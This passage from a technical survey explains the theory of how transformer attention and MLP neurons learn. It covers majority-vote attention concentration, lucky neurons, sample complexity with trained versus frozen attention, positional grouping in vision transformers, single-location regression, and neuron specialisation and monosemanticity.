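Later work assumes less about the initial weights. Wang and colleagues start all weights at zero, as do Han and Ghoshdastidar, and Yang and colleagues start from random weights. These results all concern tasks other than majority voting and networks with a linear output, so none shows that the majority-voting theorem holds without its assumption about initialization.

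The noise level $\tau$ in the tokens must also not exceed $\sigma$ or $\delta$. Since $\sigma$ shrinks as $1/M$, data with many patterns must be less noisy.

Confusion tokens must be sufficiently outnumbered. If $\alpha_\#$ is the average fraction of confusion tokens and $\alpha_*$ the average fraction of label-relevant ones, the theorem requires

$$\alpha_* \ge \frac{\alpha_\#}{e^{-(\delta+\tau)}\,\bigl(1-(\sigma+\tau)\bigr)}.$$

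With a perfect initial model and no noise, relevant tokens only have to be at least as common as confusion tokens. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.2$ and negligible noise, they have to be 1.36 times as common, and raising $\delta$ to 0.4 increases this to 1.66 times. The condition ensures that relevant tokens change the query and key matrices more than confusion tokens do. A majority of just one token is enough to determine the label, so the theorem doesn't cover data in which the vote is usually close.

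The outgoing weights stay fixed, so a neuron that pushes towards the positive class does so throughout, and training can only change what activates it. The proof requires enough neurons for each class that already respond to the right pattern, which Li and colleagues call lucky neurons. To have enough of them, the network needs on the order of at least $M^2 \ln N$ neurons, where $N$ is the number of training examples.

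### How the query and key vectors grow

Let $q_1(t)$ be the key vector of pattern $\mu_1$ after $t$ steps, and $r_1(t)$ its query vector, both without noise. Li and colleagues show that training changes their lengths but not their directions:

$$q_1(t+1) = \sqrt{1+K(t)}\;q_1(t), \qquad r_1(t+1) = \sqrt{1+Q(t)}\;r_1(t),$$

where $K(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are positive. The vectors of $\mu_2$ follow the same rule. The vectors of the other patterns keep roughly their original size along their own directions. Because the growth is multiplicative, a longer vector gains more from the same factor, and the attention score gains from both vectors, being their inner product.

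The factors shrink during training. The gradient for a key depends on the difference between that key and the attention-weighted average of all the keys. Once most of a query's attention is on copies of $\mu_1$, that average is almost equal to the key of $\mu_1$, so the gradient for that key is small. As a result, the squared length of the key grows only to the order of $\ln T$ after $T$ steps.

A simplified calculation shows how this leads to a rate of $O(1/t)$. With the hinge loss, the error signal from an example stays constant until its output reaches the required margin. When attention is already well concentrated, the gap in score then grows at a rate proportional to the attention that is still on other tokens, which is itself proportional to $e^{-g}$. So

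$$\frac{dg}{dt} = c\,e^{-g}, \qquad g(t) = \ln(1 + ct)$$

for some constant $c$ and a gap that starts at zero. The attention left on other tokens is then

$$1 - P = \frac{1-\alpha_*}{1 + \alpha_* c t},$$

which falls in proportion to $1/t$ once $t$ is large. Going from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many steps as it took to reach 10%. Li and colleagues prove this rate for the late part of training in the full model. The total approaches $1 - \eta^C$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $C$ a large constant, so smaller steps allow it to end closer to 1.

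### Which queries attend to the relevant tokens

The growth rule is the same for both deciding patterns, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Copies of each pattern come to attend to copies of the same pattern, whatever the label is. The queries of irrelevant tokens also gain components along both patterns' directions, so these tokens come to attend to both patterns.

The network can still predict correctly because its output averages over all positions. In the positive example with 15 relevant, 10 confusion and 25 irrelevant tokens, suppose relevant and confusion tokens attend only to copies of their own pattern, while irrelevant tokens split their attention between relevant and confusion tokens in proportion to their numbers. Each relevant query then provides evidence of 1 for the correct label, each confusion query $-1$, and each irrelevant query $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The average is 0.2, twice the value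 under uniform attention.

However, in this example the average total attention on relevant tokens is only 0.6. Li and colleagues state their concentration result for every query token, which would bring the average close to 1. The growth rules in their proof support this result for label-relevant queries but suggest the opposite for confusion tokens. For irrelevant queries, the proof gives a lower bound only up to a constant factor, which is too weak to show that the total goes to 1. When confusion tokens are rare, this makes little difference.

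Li and colleagues measured the total attention on label-relevant tokens in a synthetic experiment with 200 training examples of 50 tokens each, where half of the tokens were relevant and 5% were confusion tokens. The average over all queries rose to nearly 1 with 5, 10, 15 and 20 patterns. If confusion tokens attended only to each other, the average would level off at about 0.91. Because the data contain so few confusion tokens, the experiment is a weak test of what they attend to.

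### How many examples training needs

Trained attention also reduces the number of examples that the theorem requires. Leaving out a term that vanishes for small step sizes, the sufficient numbers with trained and with frozen query and key matrices are of order

$$N_{\text{trained}} \sim \frac{1}{\bigl(\alpha_* - c(\sigma+\tau)\bigr)^2}, \qquad N_{\text{frozen}} \sim \frac{1}{\bigl(\alpha_*(\alpha_* - \sigma - \tau)\bigr)^2},$$

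where $c$ is a constant. If the errors and the noise are small, these are about $\alpha_*^{-2}$ and $\alpha_*^{-4}$. For $\alpha_* = 0.5$ the two differ by a factor of 4, and for $\alpha_* = 0.1$ by a factor of 100, apart from constants that the theorem does not specify.

The exponents depend on whether the useful signal contains the fraction $\alpha_*$ once or twice. The proof counts signal only from positions where the query itself is relevant, which are a fraction $\alpha_*$ of all positions. If attention is frozen, relevant tokens also make up only a fraction of order $\alpha_*$ of each query's mixture, so the signal is of order $\alpha_*^2$. Once attention has concentrated, the mixture consists almost entirely of relevant tokens and the signal is of order $\alpha_*$. Averaging over $N$ examples leaves a random error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithms, and $N$ must be large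 enough for the signal to exceed it. The required number of training steps is proportional to $1/\alpha_*$.

Both bounds give a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than necessary. A network with frozen attention might need far fewer than $\alpha_*^{-4}$, so comparing the two formulas does not prove that training attention helps. Li and colleagues concede this in a footnote. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they derived both bounds by the same technique, with the attention layer as the only difference. But the same technique can give a tighter bound for one network than for another, so their experiments are better evidence that training attention helps.

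Those experiments used 20 networks for each combination of $\alpha_*$ and $N$, and counted a run as successful if its test loss was below 0.001. The number of examples needed was almost linear in $\alpha_*^{-2}$ when attention was trained and almost linear in $\alpha_*^{-4}$ when the query and key matrices were frozen, although freezing them removed only 1% of the trainable weights. Varying the quality of the initial model also gave the predicted pattern, with $1/\sqrt{N}$ falling linearly as $\sigma$ rose.

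In the test with trained attention, though, $\alpha_*$ could only lie between 0.25 and 0.5, because the irrelevant patterns always made up half of the tokens. Every increase in relevant tokens also removed an equal number of confusion tokens, so the test cannot separate the two effects. All the data came from the model that the theorem describes.

### Removing irrelevant tokens

If the required number of examples depends on $\alpha_*$, removing irrelevant tokens before training should help. Suppose that 20 of 50 tokens are relevant. Removing 10 irrelevant ones raises $\alpha_*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 and cuts $\alpha_*^{-2}$ from 6.25 to 4, a reduction of 36%. Removing especially noisy tokens should help too, by lowering $\tau$. (One of the paper's summary points says that removing irrelevant tokens reduces $\alpha_*$, which is a slip: the theorem and the remarks that follow it have the direction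 right.)

Li and colleagues tested this with 80 synthetic training examples in which 60% of the tokens were relevant. Over 20 repetitions, removing irrelevant or noisy tokens lowered the test loss. Removing tokens at random did not, as the theorem predicts, because random removal leaves $\alpha_*$ the same on average. This rules out the explanation that shorter inputs are easier to learn from.

They set CIFAR-10 pictures into photographs of plants and started from a network trained on CIFAR-100. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, test accuracy rose as they removed more of the background, raising $\alpha_*$ from about 0.66 to 1. They also ran ten trials for each combination of $\alpha_*$ and $N$ to see how many examples each level of background required to reach 77.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment with birds and airplanes, they made the background correlate with the label.

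The experiment on photographs supports the prediction that background tokens increase the number of training examples needed, even though its network has layer normalisation and skip connections, which the theorem does not cover. It is weaker evidence about attention, because removing irrelevant input would improve any method that wastes effort on it. Li and colleagues also see their theorem as justifying methods that prune the tokens with the least attention. That justification requires the attention weights to identify the background, which the accuracy figures do not show.

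### When positions determine relevance

In the majority-vote model, a token's relevance depends on its content, not its position. Real images also have spatial structure, which attention can use. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) studies a task where single patches are ambiguous and have to be read in groups.

They divide the patch positions into groups of equal size, such as square blocks. In each image, one randomly chosen group carries the signal, and every patch in it shows the same feature, with a plus sign in positive examples and a minus sign in negative ones. Patches outside that group usually contain only noise, but occasionally show the feature with a random sign. Suppose an image has 16 patches in four blocks of four. If the signal block has four plus signs and each other block has two minus signs, the minus signs outnumber the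 plus signs six to four, yet the label is positive. The labelling rule adds up the signs within each block and discards any sum whose absolute value is at most 90% of the block size. The threshold here is 3.6, so only the signal block counts. A predictor that applies one function to a weighted sum of the patches mislabels at least one image in eight.

The attention scores in their model depend only on the positional encodings, which are learned vectors that represent each patch's position. The attention weights are therefore the same for every image and cannot single out the signal block. They can average each patch with the rest of its block, so only queries inside the signal block attend to label-relevant tokens. In the example, this averaging gives 1 in the signal block and $-0.5$ in the others, and a nonlinear layer can then pick out the larger value.

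Jelassi and colleagues call this grouping patch association. A model has learned it if, for each position, the most similar positional encodings are exactly those of the positions in its group. They proved that gradient descent on a one-layer model with one head learns the grouping and classifies new images correctly, whether training uses the average loss over all possible images or a finite training set. They also proved that a transformer can classify almost perfectly without learning this grouping, even when the most similar encodings for each position all lie outside its group. The explanation for why models learn the grouping therefore has to involve the training, because good accuracy alone cannot explain it.

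The grouping also depends on the data. When Jelassi and colleagues replaced the patches with pure Gaussian noise and labelled them with a convolutional network, a one-layer vision transformer reached a small test error, but its positional encodings did not show the groups. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, by contrast, nearby patches ended up with similar encodings. Transformers trained on CIFAR-100 learned spatial structure even after the researchers permuted the pixels, so the grouping does not require neighbouring patches to belong together.

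Li and colleagues, in concurrent work, note that this model simplifies the usual attention map and uses a polynomial in place of ReLU. In return, it covers a more general labelling rule. Jelassi and colleagues defend the simpler attention map with experiments in which position-only attention performed about as well as ordinary attention on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet.

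### Selecting the positions that a query lists

The relevant positions can also change from one example to the next. Wang and colleagues study a task where the input has $T$ tokens filled with random numbers, plus a query that lists $q$ positions. The correct output is the average of the tokens at those positions. Because the tokens' contents are unrelated to which positions are relevant, attention has to match the listed positions against the positional encodings.

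In the simplest version, every position has its own coordinate, and the query is the sum of the coordinates of the listed positions. Wang and colleagues merge the query and key matrices into one and train it together with the value matrix. Both start at zero. By symmetry, training then reduces to two numbers. One is the gap $C$ in attention score between listed and unlisted positions. The other, $\alpha$, is a factor by which the value matrix multiplies the contents, and its ideal final value is 1. Each listed position has the attention weight

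$$s = \frac{1}{q + (T-q)e^{-C}},$$

so the total on relevant tokens is $P = qs$, in agreement with the earlier formula. For small steps of size $\eta$ and tokens of dimension $d$, the gap grows approximately at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{\eta d}{q(T-1)}\,\alpha P(1-P)\left[1 - \alpha\,\frac{TP - q}{T - q}\right].$$

At the start $\alpha = 0$, so attention does not begin to learn until the value matrix has, just as in other models it does not begin until the output weights have. Later the factor $1-P$, the attention still on unlisted tokens, slows the growth as it shrinks. The last bracket also shrinks as the prediction improves, because the squared loss has a smaller gradient when the error is small. The hinge loss does not cause this additional slowdown until an example reaches its margin.

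The factor $\alpha$ overshoots its final value as attention concentrates on the listed tokens. With 200 tokens and 3 listed positions, its best value is 1 when attention is uniform, about 4.5 when the listed tokens hold 15% of the attention, 2 when they hold half, and 1 again when they hold all of it. The value matrix first compensates for diluted attention, then reverses that compensation as attention concentrates. Han and Ghoshdastidar observed a similar overshoot in joint training on their string task.

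Wang and colleagues proved that the loss falls below any small $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $T^2 d/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with 200 tokens, 3 listed positions and a fresh batch of 256 examples at every step, the inverse of the loss grew linearly, as this result predicts. The proof does not need the favourable start that Li and colleagues assume, but it uses the average loss over all possible inputs and, unlike theirs, does not bound the number of training examples needed.

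A fully connected network, which has no attention, needs at least $Td$ neurons in its first layer to come close to the right answer. A transformer can work with a width of order $d + q\ln T$ if the positional encodings are nearly perpendicular vectors of moderate length. When training resampled these encodings at every step, a model trained on 200 tokens also learned to handle inputs of 250 to 400 tokens. With one fixed set of encodings, the error on longer inputs never went to zero.

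### Separating relevance from the answer

In the majority-vote model, one pattern does two jobs: it marks a token as relevant and also says which label is right. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, give these jobs to two hidden directions. Each input has $L$ tokens of dimension $d$, and only the token at a random position $J_0$ matters. Its mean is $\sqrt{d/2}\,k^*$, while all other tokens have mean zero. The target is

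$$Y = X_{J_0}^{\top} v^* + \text{noise}.$$

The unit vector $k^*$ therefore identifies which token to look at, and the unit vector $v^*$ identifies what to read from it. Neither is known in advance, and the analysis assumes that they are perpendicular. Marion and colleagues give the example of a question followed by an answer, where only the answer's sentiment matters. Here $k^*$ would pick out an emotional word in the answer, and $v^*$ would distinguish positive words from negative ones. Only one word aligns with $k^*$, although several may align with $v^*$.

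Linear predictors do no better than a constant prediction on this task because the relevant token's position varies between inputs. Vector length does not help either if the relevant token has variance 1/2 in each direction and the others have variance 1, since the average squared lengths are then equal. However, the relevant token can be distinguished by its projection onto $k^*$, which is about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 20 when $d = 800$, while the projections of the other tokens have a standard deviation of 1.

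The model that Marion and colleagues analyse has one trainable vector $k$ for finding the token and another, $v$, for reading it:

$$T(X) = w_1\, v^{\top} X_1 + \dots + w_L\, v^{\top} X_L, \qquad w_\ell = \operatorname{erf}(\lambda\, k^{\top} X_\ell).$$

The error function, erf, which rises from $-1$ to 1, replaces softmax. Softmax couples all the tokens, whereas erf treats each separately and makes exact averages over Gaussian data possible. The weights no longer sum to one and can be negative, so the total weight on the relevant token does not mean what it does under softmax. Selectivity depends on the scale $\lambda$. With $d = 800$, $k = k^*$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a typical relevant token gets a weight of 0.995, and an irrelevant token whose projection is 1 gets 0.11. A much larger $\lambda$ would give the irrelevant tokens large weights too.

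With the correct directions, this predictor approaches the best possible performance as the dimension grows. Marion and colleagues also show that gradient descent on the average loss, with $k$ and $v$ kept at unit length, recovers the hidden structure even though the problem is not convex. The loss depends on the two trainable vectors only through five inner products, which makes the training tractable, as symmetry does for Wang and colleagues.

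Marion and colleagues connected the task to language through experiments with pretrained transformers. They trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of synthetic sentences from the classification token, an extra token that collects information about the whole input. The classifier had chance accuracy (50%) on the token's initial embedding but high accuracy in the hidden layers. Information from the informative word had therefore reached the classification token, but the result does not show how training built the attention that carried it there.

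Marion and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a fixed input length, independent tokens and a single relevant token. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) lets the length vary up to a maximum and returns to softmax. It also adds a version of the task in which the relevant token is the one with the largest projection on $k^*$ and has no shifted mean, so a token's relevance depends on the other tokens in the same input.

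## How MLP neurons become specialised

In the MLP that follows attention, some neurons come to respond to one label-relevant pattern, while others hardly change. The random starting weights largely determine which neurons specialise, because an input changes a ReLU neuron's weights only if the neuron is already active on that input.

### One neuron and one pattern

Take a single ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$ and a fixed outgoing weight $a$. Its input is a pattern $p$ of length 1, and its contribution to the output is $a\max\{w^\top p, 0\}$. As long as an example with label $y$ has a positive hinge loss, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the incoming weights by

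$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} \eta\, y\, a\, p & \text{if } w^\top p > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The neuron's response to the pattern, $w^\top p$, therefore moves by $\eta y a$ or not at all. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a positive example, the four sign combinations give these results:

| Starting response | Outgoing weight | Response after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | +0.5 | 0.17, 0.22, 0.27 | grows |
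| 0.12 | −0.5 | 0.07, 0.02, −0.03 | shrinks, then stops |
| −0.12 | +0.5 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12 | stays put |
| −0.12 | −0.5 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12 | stays put |

The changes to both active neurons raise the output. The first adds more to it, and the second subtracts less until it becomes inactive. The third neuron's outgoing weight would let it raise the output too, but it gets no gradient because it is inactive.

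In a negative example, the two cases for active neurons swap. Suppose $p_1$ occurs only in positive examples and $p_2$ only in negative ones. A neuron with an outgoing weight of +0.5 starts with a response of 0.12 to both. After three steps on each, its responses to $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 0.27 and −0.03, so it is active only on $p_1$. Its response to a pattern that is equally common in both classes changes little, for the same reason that the leaf pattern's output weight changes little.

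With attention, the neuron receives mixtures of patterns, and it can be active on a mixture without being active on every pattern in it. Suppose positive examples give $0.6p_1 + 0.4p_2$ and negative ones give $0.4p_1 + 0.6p_2$. A neuron with an outgoing weight of +0.5 and responses of −0.12 to $p_1$ and 0.30 to $p_2$ is active on both mixtures. Each positive example raises its response to $p_1$ by 0.03, and each negative example lowers it by 0.02, so the response is positive after 13 pairs. On pure patterns, this neuron would never have learned $p_1$. The starting sign is therefore less final when inputs are mixed, but learning is slower, at 0.01 per pair instead of 0.05.

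### Lucky neurons

Li and colleagues prove the sign argument for their majority-vote model. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ now be perpendicular unit vectors close to the patterns' initial values, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ corresponding to the two deciding patterns. A neuron is lucky for $\mu_1$ if, before training, it is active on the mixture that attention produces for a query carrying $\mu_1$. The written definition includes only this condition, but the proof also relies on the neuron's outgoing weight being positive for $\mu_1$ and negative for $\mu_2$.

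A neuron's starting weights point in a random direction, so about half of the neurons are active on any given mixture, and about half of those have the right outgoing sign. Errors in the initial model somewhat lower the share that meets both conditions, but Li and colleagues prove that it stays above a constant. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the size they used in their synthetic experiments, roughly 250 would be lucky for each deciding pattern.

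Let $w_i(t)$ be the incoming weights of a neuron that is lucky for $\mu_1$, after $t$ steps. Up to constant factors, its component along $p_1$ is at least

$$w_i(t)^\top p_1 \;\gtrsim\; \xi\left(1 + c\,\alpha_*^2\,P(t)\,t^2\right),$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the starting weights, $\alpha_*$ the fraction of label-relevant tokens, $P(t)$ the attention on them, and $c$ a number that depends on the step size. The constant push in the table would give growth in proportion to $t$. The square arises because the value vectors grow at the same time.

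The neuron's components along the other patterns are at most of order $1/\sqrt{B}$ times its component along $p_1$, where $B$ is the batch size. The effects of irrelevant patterns cancel only on average, and a batch of $B$ examples contains a random imbalance of about $1/\sqrt{B}$. Unlucky neurons, which are lucky for neither deciding pattern, have no component larger than $1/\sqrt{B}$ times the main component of a lucky neuron. A later theorem on pruning in-context learners relies on a similar gap in size.

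With a batch of 100, and ignoring constants, each of the other components could be up to a tenth as large as the main one. The cosine similarity between the neuron and $p_1$ would then be at least 0.98 with 5 patterns, 0.92 with 20 and 0.71 with 100. The theorem only requires the batch size to exceed an unspecified constant, so it guarantees that the neuron's component along the deciding pattern is larger than its component along any other pattern, but not that the neuron is almost perfectly aligned with the deciding pattern when there are many patterns.

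Li and colleagues sketch an extension of the sign argument to four classes, labelled $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, in which each neuron has two outgoing weights. A neuron with outgoing signs $(1,-1)$ grows on the pattern of class $(1,-1)$, and class $(-1,1)$ pushes it away from that class's pattern. For the other two classes, the pushes from the two outputs cancel.

### Why the proof needs a wide layer

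The theorem requires a width of order $M^2 \ln N$ for $M$ patterns and $N$ training examples, which is far more than a network needs to have some lucky neurons. If a quarter of neurons are lucky for $\mu_1$, a layer of 20 has about a 0.3% chance of having none.

The extra width keeps lucky neurons active during training. Training adds neurons' weight vectors to the value vectors, and each weight vector has random components besides the useful one. If these did not cancel, the mixture could turn toward a direction on which some lucky neurons are inactive, and those neurons would stop learning. Averaging over $m$ neurons leaves a random deviation of order $\sqrt{(\ln N)/m}$, where the logarithm allows the bound to hold for all examples at once. The proof works only if this deviation is at most of order $1/M$, which gives the condition on the width.

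After the first step, the neurons' directions are no longer uniformly random, and Li and colleagues give only an approximate argument that the same bound still holds. The exponent of $M$ is therefore less certain than the mechanism. In their experiments with 200 examples, attention concentrated with 1,000 neurons for both 5 and 20 patterns, although $M^2 \ln N$ rises from about 130 to about 2,100. This is consistent with the theorem, which leaves the constant open, but it is not evidence that the width must grow with $M^2$.

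### Feedback into the value matrix

A positive example changes the value vector of $\mu_1$ by adding the weight vectors of active neurons with positive outgoing weights and subtracting those of active neurons with negative ones. Li and colleagues show that the lucky neurons dominate this sum. These neurons' shared component is along $p_1$, so the value vector grows mainly in that direction. The value vectors of irrelevant tokens receive the same update, scaled down by a factor below 1 that bounds the overlap between patterns.

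The longer value vector then gives the neurons a larger gradient. Suppose a layer has 400 neurons with outgoing weights of $\pm 0.05$, and 100 of them are lucky, with a response of 0.12 per unit length of the value vector. The value vector starts at length 1, attention is entirely on $\mu_1$, and the step size is 0.1. The first step raises each lucky neuron's response by 0.005, to 0.125. It also lengthens the value vector by 0.06, because all 100 neurons push it in the same direction. After the second step, the response is 0.130 and the length is 1.12, so the lucky neurons' total output has risen from 0.60 to 0.73. With a frozen value vector, it would have risen to 0.65.

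Attention is part of the same loop, because larger values and stronger neurons give the attention scores a larger gradient. More attention on $\mu_1$ then raises $P(t)$, which speeds up the neurons' growth. Each bound in the proof depends on the others at the previous step, so Li and colleagues prove the claims about neurons, attention and values in a single induction.

### Specialised weights and selective activity

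A neuron whose weights align with one pattern may still be active on inputs without that pattern. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) measured weight alignment and activation separately. They studied MLPs without attention, so their results concern only the second half of a transformer layer, on inputs that attention has not mixed.

Their first experiment has 25 equally common clusters of inputs in 60 dimensions. In cluster $c$, coordinate $c$ is close to 1 and the rest of the first 25 are close to 0, so these coordinates identify the cluster. The target is a function of coordinate $25 + c$ alone, plus a little noise, and the function differs between clusters. The last 10 coordinates are irrelevant. A network with 4,096 hidden neurons learns to predict the target from 500,000 examples without cluster labels.

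Let $u_c$ be the unit vector along the coordinate that identifies cluster $c$, $v_c$ the one along the coordinate that determines the target there, and $h_j(x)$ the activation of neuron $j$. The two scores are

$$\text{specialisation} = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w_j^\top u_c)^2 + (w_j^\top v_c)^2}}{\lVert w_j \rVert}, \qquad \text{monosemanticity} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j(x)^2 \mid c]}{\sum_{r=1}^{25} \mathbb{E}[h_j(x)^2 \mid r]}.$$

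A neuron's specialisation score is 1 if its weights lie entirely in the two directions that matter for one cluster, and Abedsoltan and colleagues count a neuron as specialised if it scores at least 0.9. The monosemanticity score is the share of the neuron's total squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that is equally active on all clusters scores 0.04, and one that scores above 0.5 counts here as monosemantic.

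A neuron's bias, the constant added before the activation function, affects only its activity. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 0.9 on coordinate $c$ and 0.436 on coordinate $25+c$ has a specialisation score of 1 whatever its bias. Without a bias, its monosemanticity score is only about 0.29, because coordinate $25+c$ also varies in the other 24 clusters and activates the neuron about half the time. With a bias of −0.9, the neuron is mostly silent outside its own cluster, and the monosemanticity score rises to about 0.78.

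Abedsoltan and colleagues compared four activation functions: ReLU, its smooth relative GELU, and the gated functions ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated unit takes the dot product of its input with each of two weight vectors, applies ReLU (in ReGLU) or a smooth variant (in SwiGLU) to one result, and multiplies it by the other. It counts as specialised only if both weight vectors align with the same cluster. The percentages cover only active neurons, defined as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the layer's total weight-based importance.

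| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised, of active | Monosemantic, of specialised | Test error (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 0.005 |

The ReLU network has the lowest share of specialised neurons but the largest number, about 610 against 335 for GELU, because it uses nearly the whole layer. Only about 10% of its active neurons are both specialised and monosemantic, compared with 36% for GELU and just over 40% for the gated functions. The GELU network has the highest share of specialised neurons, but both gated networks predict better, so a higher share does not by itself mean a lower error.

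Gating may make a unit more selective because one factor can switch the unit off outside its cluster while the other produces the prediction. The model of Marion and colleagues similarly uses one vector to find the relevant token and another to read it.

Chance does not explain these numbers. Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the direction of each neuron's weights within the cluster-identifying coordinates and within the predictive coordinates, while keeping the amount of weight on each group the same. Almost no neuron then reached a score of 0.9, and none of 5,000 randomisations matched a trained network.

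The result also held in a second experiment, where 50 clusters shared 20 identifying and 20 predictive dimensions, so their directions overlapped. With ReLU, 22% of active neurons specialised, and 99.5% of those were monosemantic. When the target depended on three directions per cluster instead of one, 95% of active ReGLU units specialised, and all of those were monosemantic. SwiGLU units were much less selective, at 57%.

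### How specialisation starts from small weights

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that neurons specialise early in training. The theorem covers a ReLU network without biases, trained by gradient flow on the average loss over all possible inputs. The inputs come from $K$ overlapping clusters in $2K$ dimensions, and the target in each cluster is the same cubic function of that cluster's predictive direction. The incoming weights start random and very small, and the outgoing weights start at zero. For any degree of alignment, if the starting weights are small enough, there is a time when each neuron is at least that closely aligned with one cluster.

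At first the network's output is almost zero, so the neurons barely affect each other's gradients. Each neuron changes direction to strengthen the correlation between its activation and the target. For a cubic target, this correlation is a sum of separate terms, one per cluster, and each of its positive local maxima involves only one cluster. A neuron that responds to a balanced mixture of clusters can be at an unstable equilibrium, where even the smallest imbalance grows.

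As with lucky neurons, a neuron's random starting direction decides what it learns. Here, however, the outgoing weights start at zero and are trained, so each one immediately takes the sign of its neuron's correlation with the target. No neuron is stuck with the wrong outgoing sign, whereas in the majority-vote model about half of the neurons active on a deciding pattern are.

Each neuron is equally likely to specialise in any cluster, so the layer must be wide enough to cover them all. The theorem's bound implies that 196 neurons cover 25 clusters with probability at least 99%.

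Under the theorem, every neuron specialises, but in the experiment with 25 clusters only 15.7% of active ReLU neurons had done so at the end. The theorem describes an early moment with tiny weights and unlimited data. The experiment used a finite dataset, biases, several kinds of target function and the Adam optimiser, and its neurons were measured after long training, by which time they had interacted. The theorem therefore explains how specialisation can begin, but not how much of it remains, and it does not show that neurons become monosemantic.

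### When specialisation saves data

To test whether specialised neurons are an advantage, Abedsoltan and colleagues compared MLPs with the Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel method. Kernel methods predict from an input's similarity to the training inputs, and this one also learns how much each input direction should count towards that similarity. It applies the same weighting to every input, so it cannot use different directions in different clusters.

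This method predicted about as well as the MLPs with one or two clusters, but the MLPs did better with 10 or 50. Given enough data, they came close to a version of the method fitted separately within each true cluster, although the MLPs were not given the cluster labels.

In another experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether a trained ReLU network had in effect learned the clusters. They grouped inputs by which neurons contributed to the network's output and fitted a separate kernel predictor to each group. These predictors performed better than a single global one and nearly as well as those fitted to the true clusters. The procedure had to be given the number of clusters.

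They also proved that the MLP is more data-efficient than the kernel method as the number of clusters $K$ grows. With on the order of $K^7$ examples, the best-fitting MLP's error tends to zero. The kernel method's error stays above zero if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of $K$, even if the method is given the true average importance of every direction. All the predictive directions are equally important when averaged over clusters, so the averages don't help the method choose among them.

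The theorem assumes that the coordinates identifying the cluster are noiseless and that the target function is bounded, smooth enough, and the same in every cluster. More importantly, it concerns the MLP that best fits the training data under a limit on weight size, and nobody has shown that gradient descent finds this MLP. Of the three questions about what a transformer can do, the theorem therefore addresses expressing and generalising, but not learning.

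That gap matters because Abedsoltan and colleagues cite a contrasting theorem by Kawata and co-authors. Under its assumptions, an ordinary network trained by gradient descent detects clusters less efficiently than a mixture of experts, which has separate parts and a built-in router that chooses between them. The experiments show that ordinary MLPs can find clusters in practice, but the researchers tested only well-separated clusters.

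The proof constructs a network from pairs of specialised neurons whose contributions cancel outside their own cluster, so the individual neurons don't have to be inactive there. The proof relies on the alignment of the weights, so it gives no separate reason for neurons to become monosemantic.

### A model without individual neurons

If specialisation is important for learning, a model that leaves it out should make wrong predictions. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) built such a model in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*. It applies one trainable matrix to the input, forms all products of the resulting coordinates, and takes a trainable weighted sum of those products. Like an MLP, it has two trainable layers with a nonlinear step between them, but it has no neurons that could differ from each other.

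For simple targets, gradient flow in this model reduces to an ordinary differential equation (ODE) in a few numbers. If the target is a single input coordinate, two are enough: the scale $s$ that the matrix gives to that coordinate, and its output weight $b$. They follow

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,b\,(1 - k s b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = k\,s\,(1 - k s b),$$

where $k$ depends on the coordinate's variance and the activation function. The scale starts small and the output weight at zero. Each grows at a rate set by the other, just as lucky neurons and value vectors do, until $ksb$ reaches 1 and the error disappears.

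Turnbull and colleagues compared the equation with MLPs of 8,192 neurons on Gaussian data whose coordinates had different variances. The predicted loss curves closely matched the measured ones for linear and quadratic targets. The equation also predicts that, other things being equal, the product of two coordinates takes $\sqrt{2}$ times as many steps to learn as the square of one, and the experiments confirmed this. For targets such as $z_1 + z_1 z_2$, the loss fell in steps at roughly the predicted times, but only when the variances were very unequal. They left out the learning times for cubic and higher targets because those runs would have taken too long.

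The prediction failed on $z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2$ with equal variances. About 500 neurons came to respond orders of magnitude more strongly than the rest, and the loss fell earlier than the equation predicted. Turnbull and colleagues also trained a comparison network with the neurons' random weights frozen, so that only a matrix shared by all neurons could change their input. This network developed no such group, and its loss followed the equation.

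This suggests that the group of 500 caused the faster learning, as Turnbull and colleagues also think. The evidence is indirect, since the frozen network differs from the MLP in more than its lack of specialisation, and each comparison used a single random start. Turnbull and colleagues also measured how strongly neurons respond, but not which pattern their weights align with. The failed target depends only on the distance from the origin, so every direction in the plane is equally useful for it. The 500 neurons may differ from the others more in the size of their weights than in their direction.

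Specialisation sometimes makes little difference to the loss. For the target $z_1 + z_1 z_2$, some neurons responded more strongly than others, but the equation still predicted the loss well. For a linear target, the neurons developed hardly any differences, because the gradient changes all neurons in the same way whatever their current weights. Differences grow when a neuron's gradient depends on its own weights. For example, ReLU blocks the gradient of an inactive neuron.

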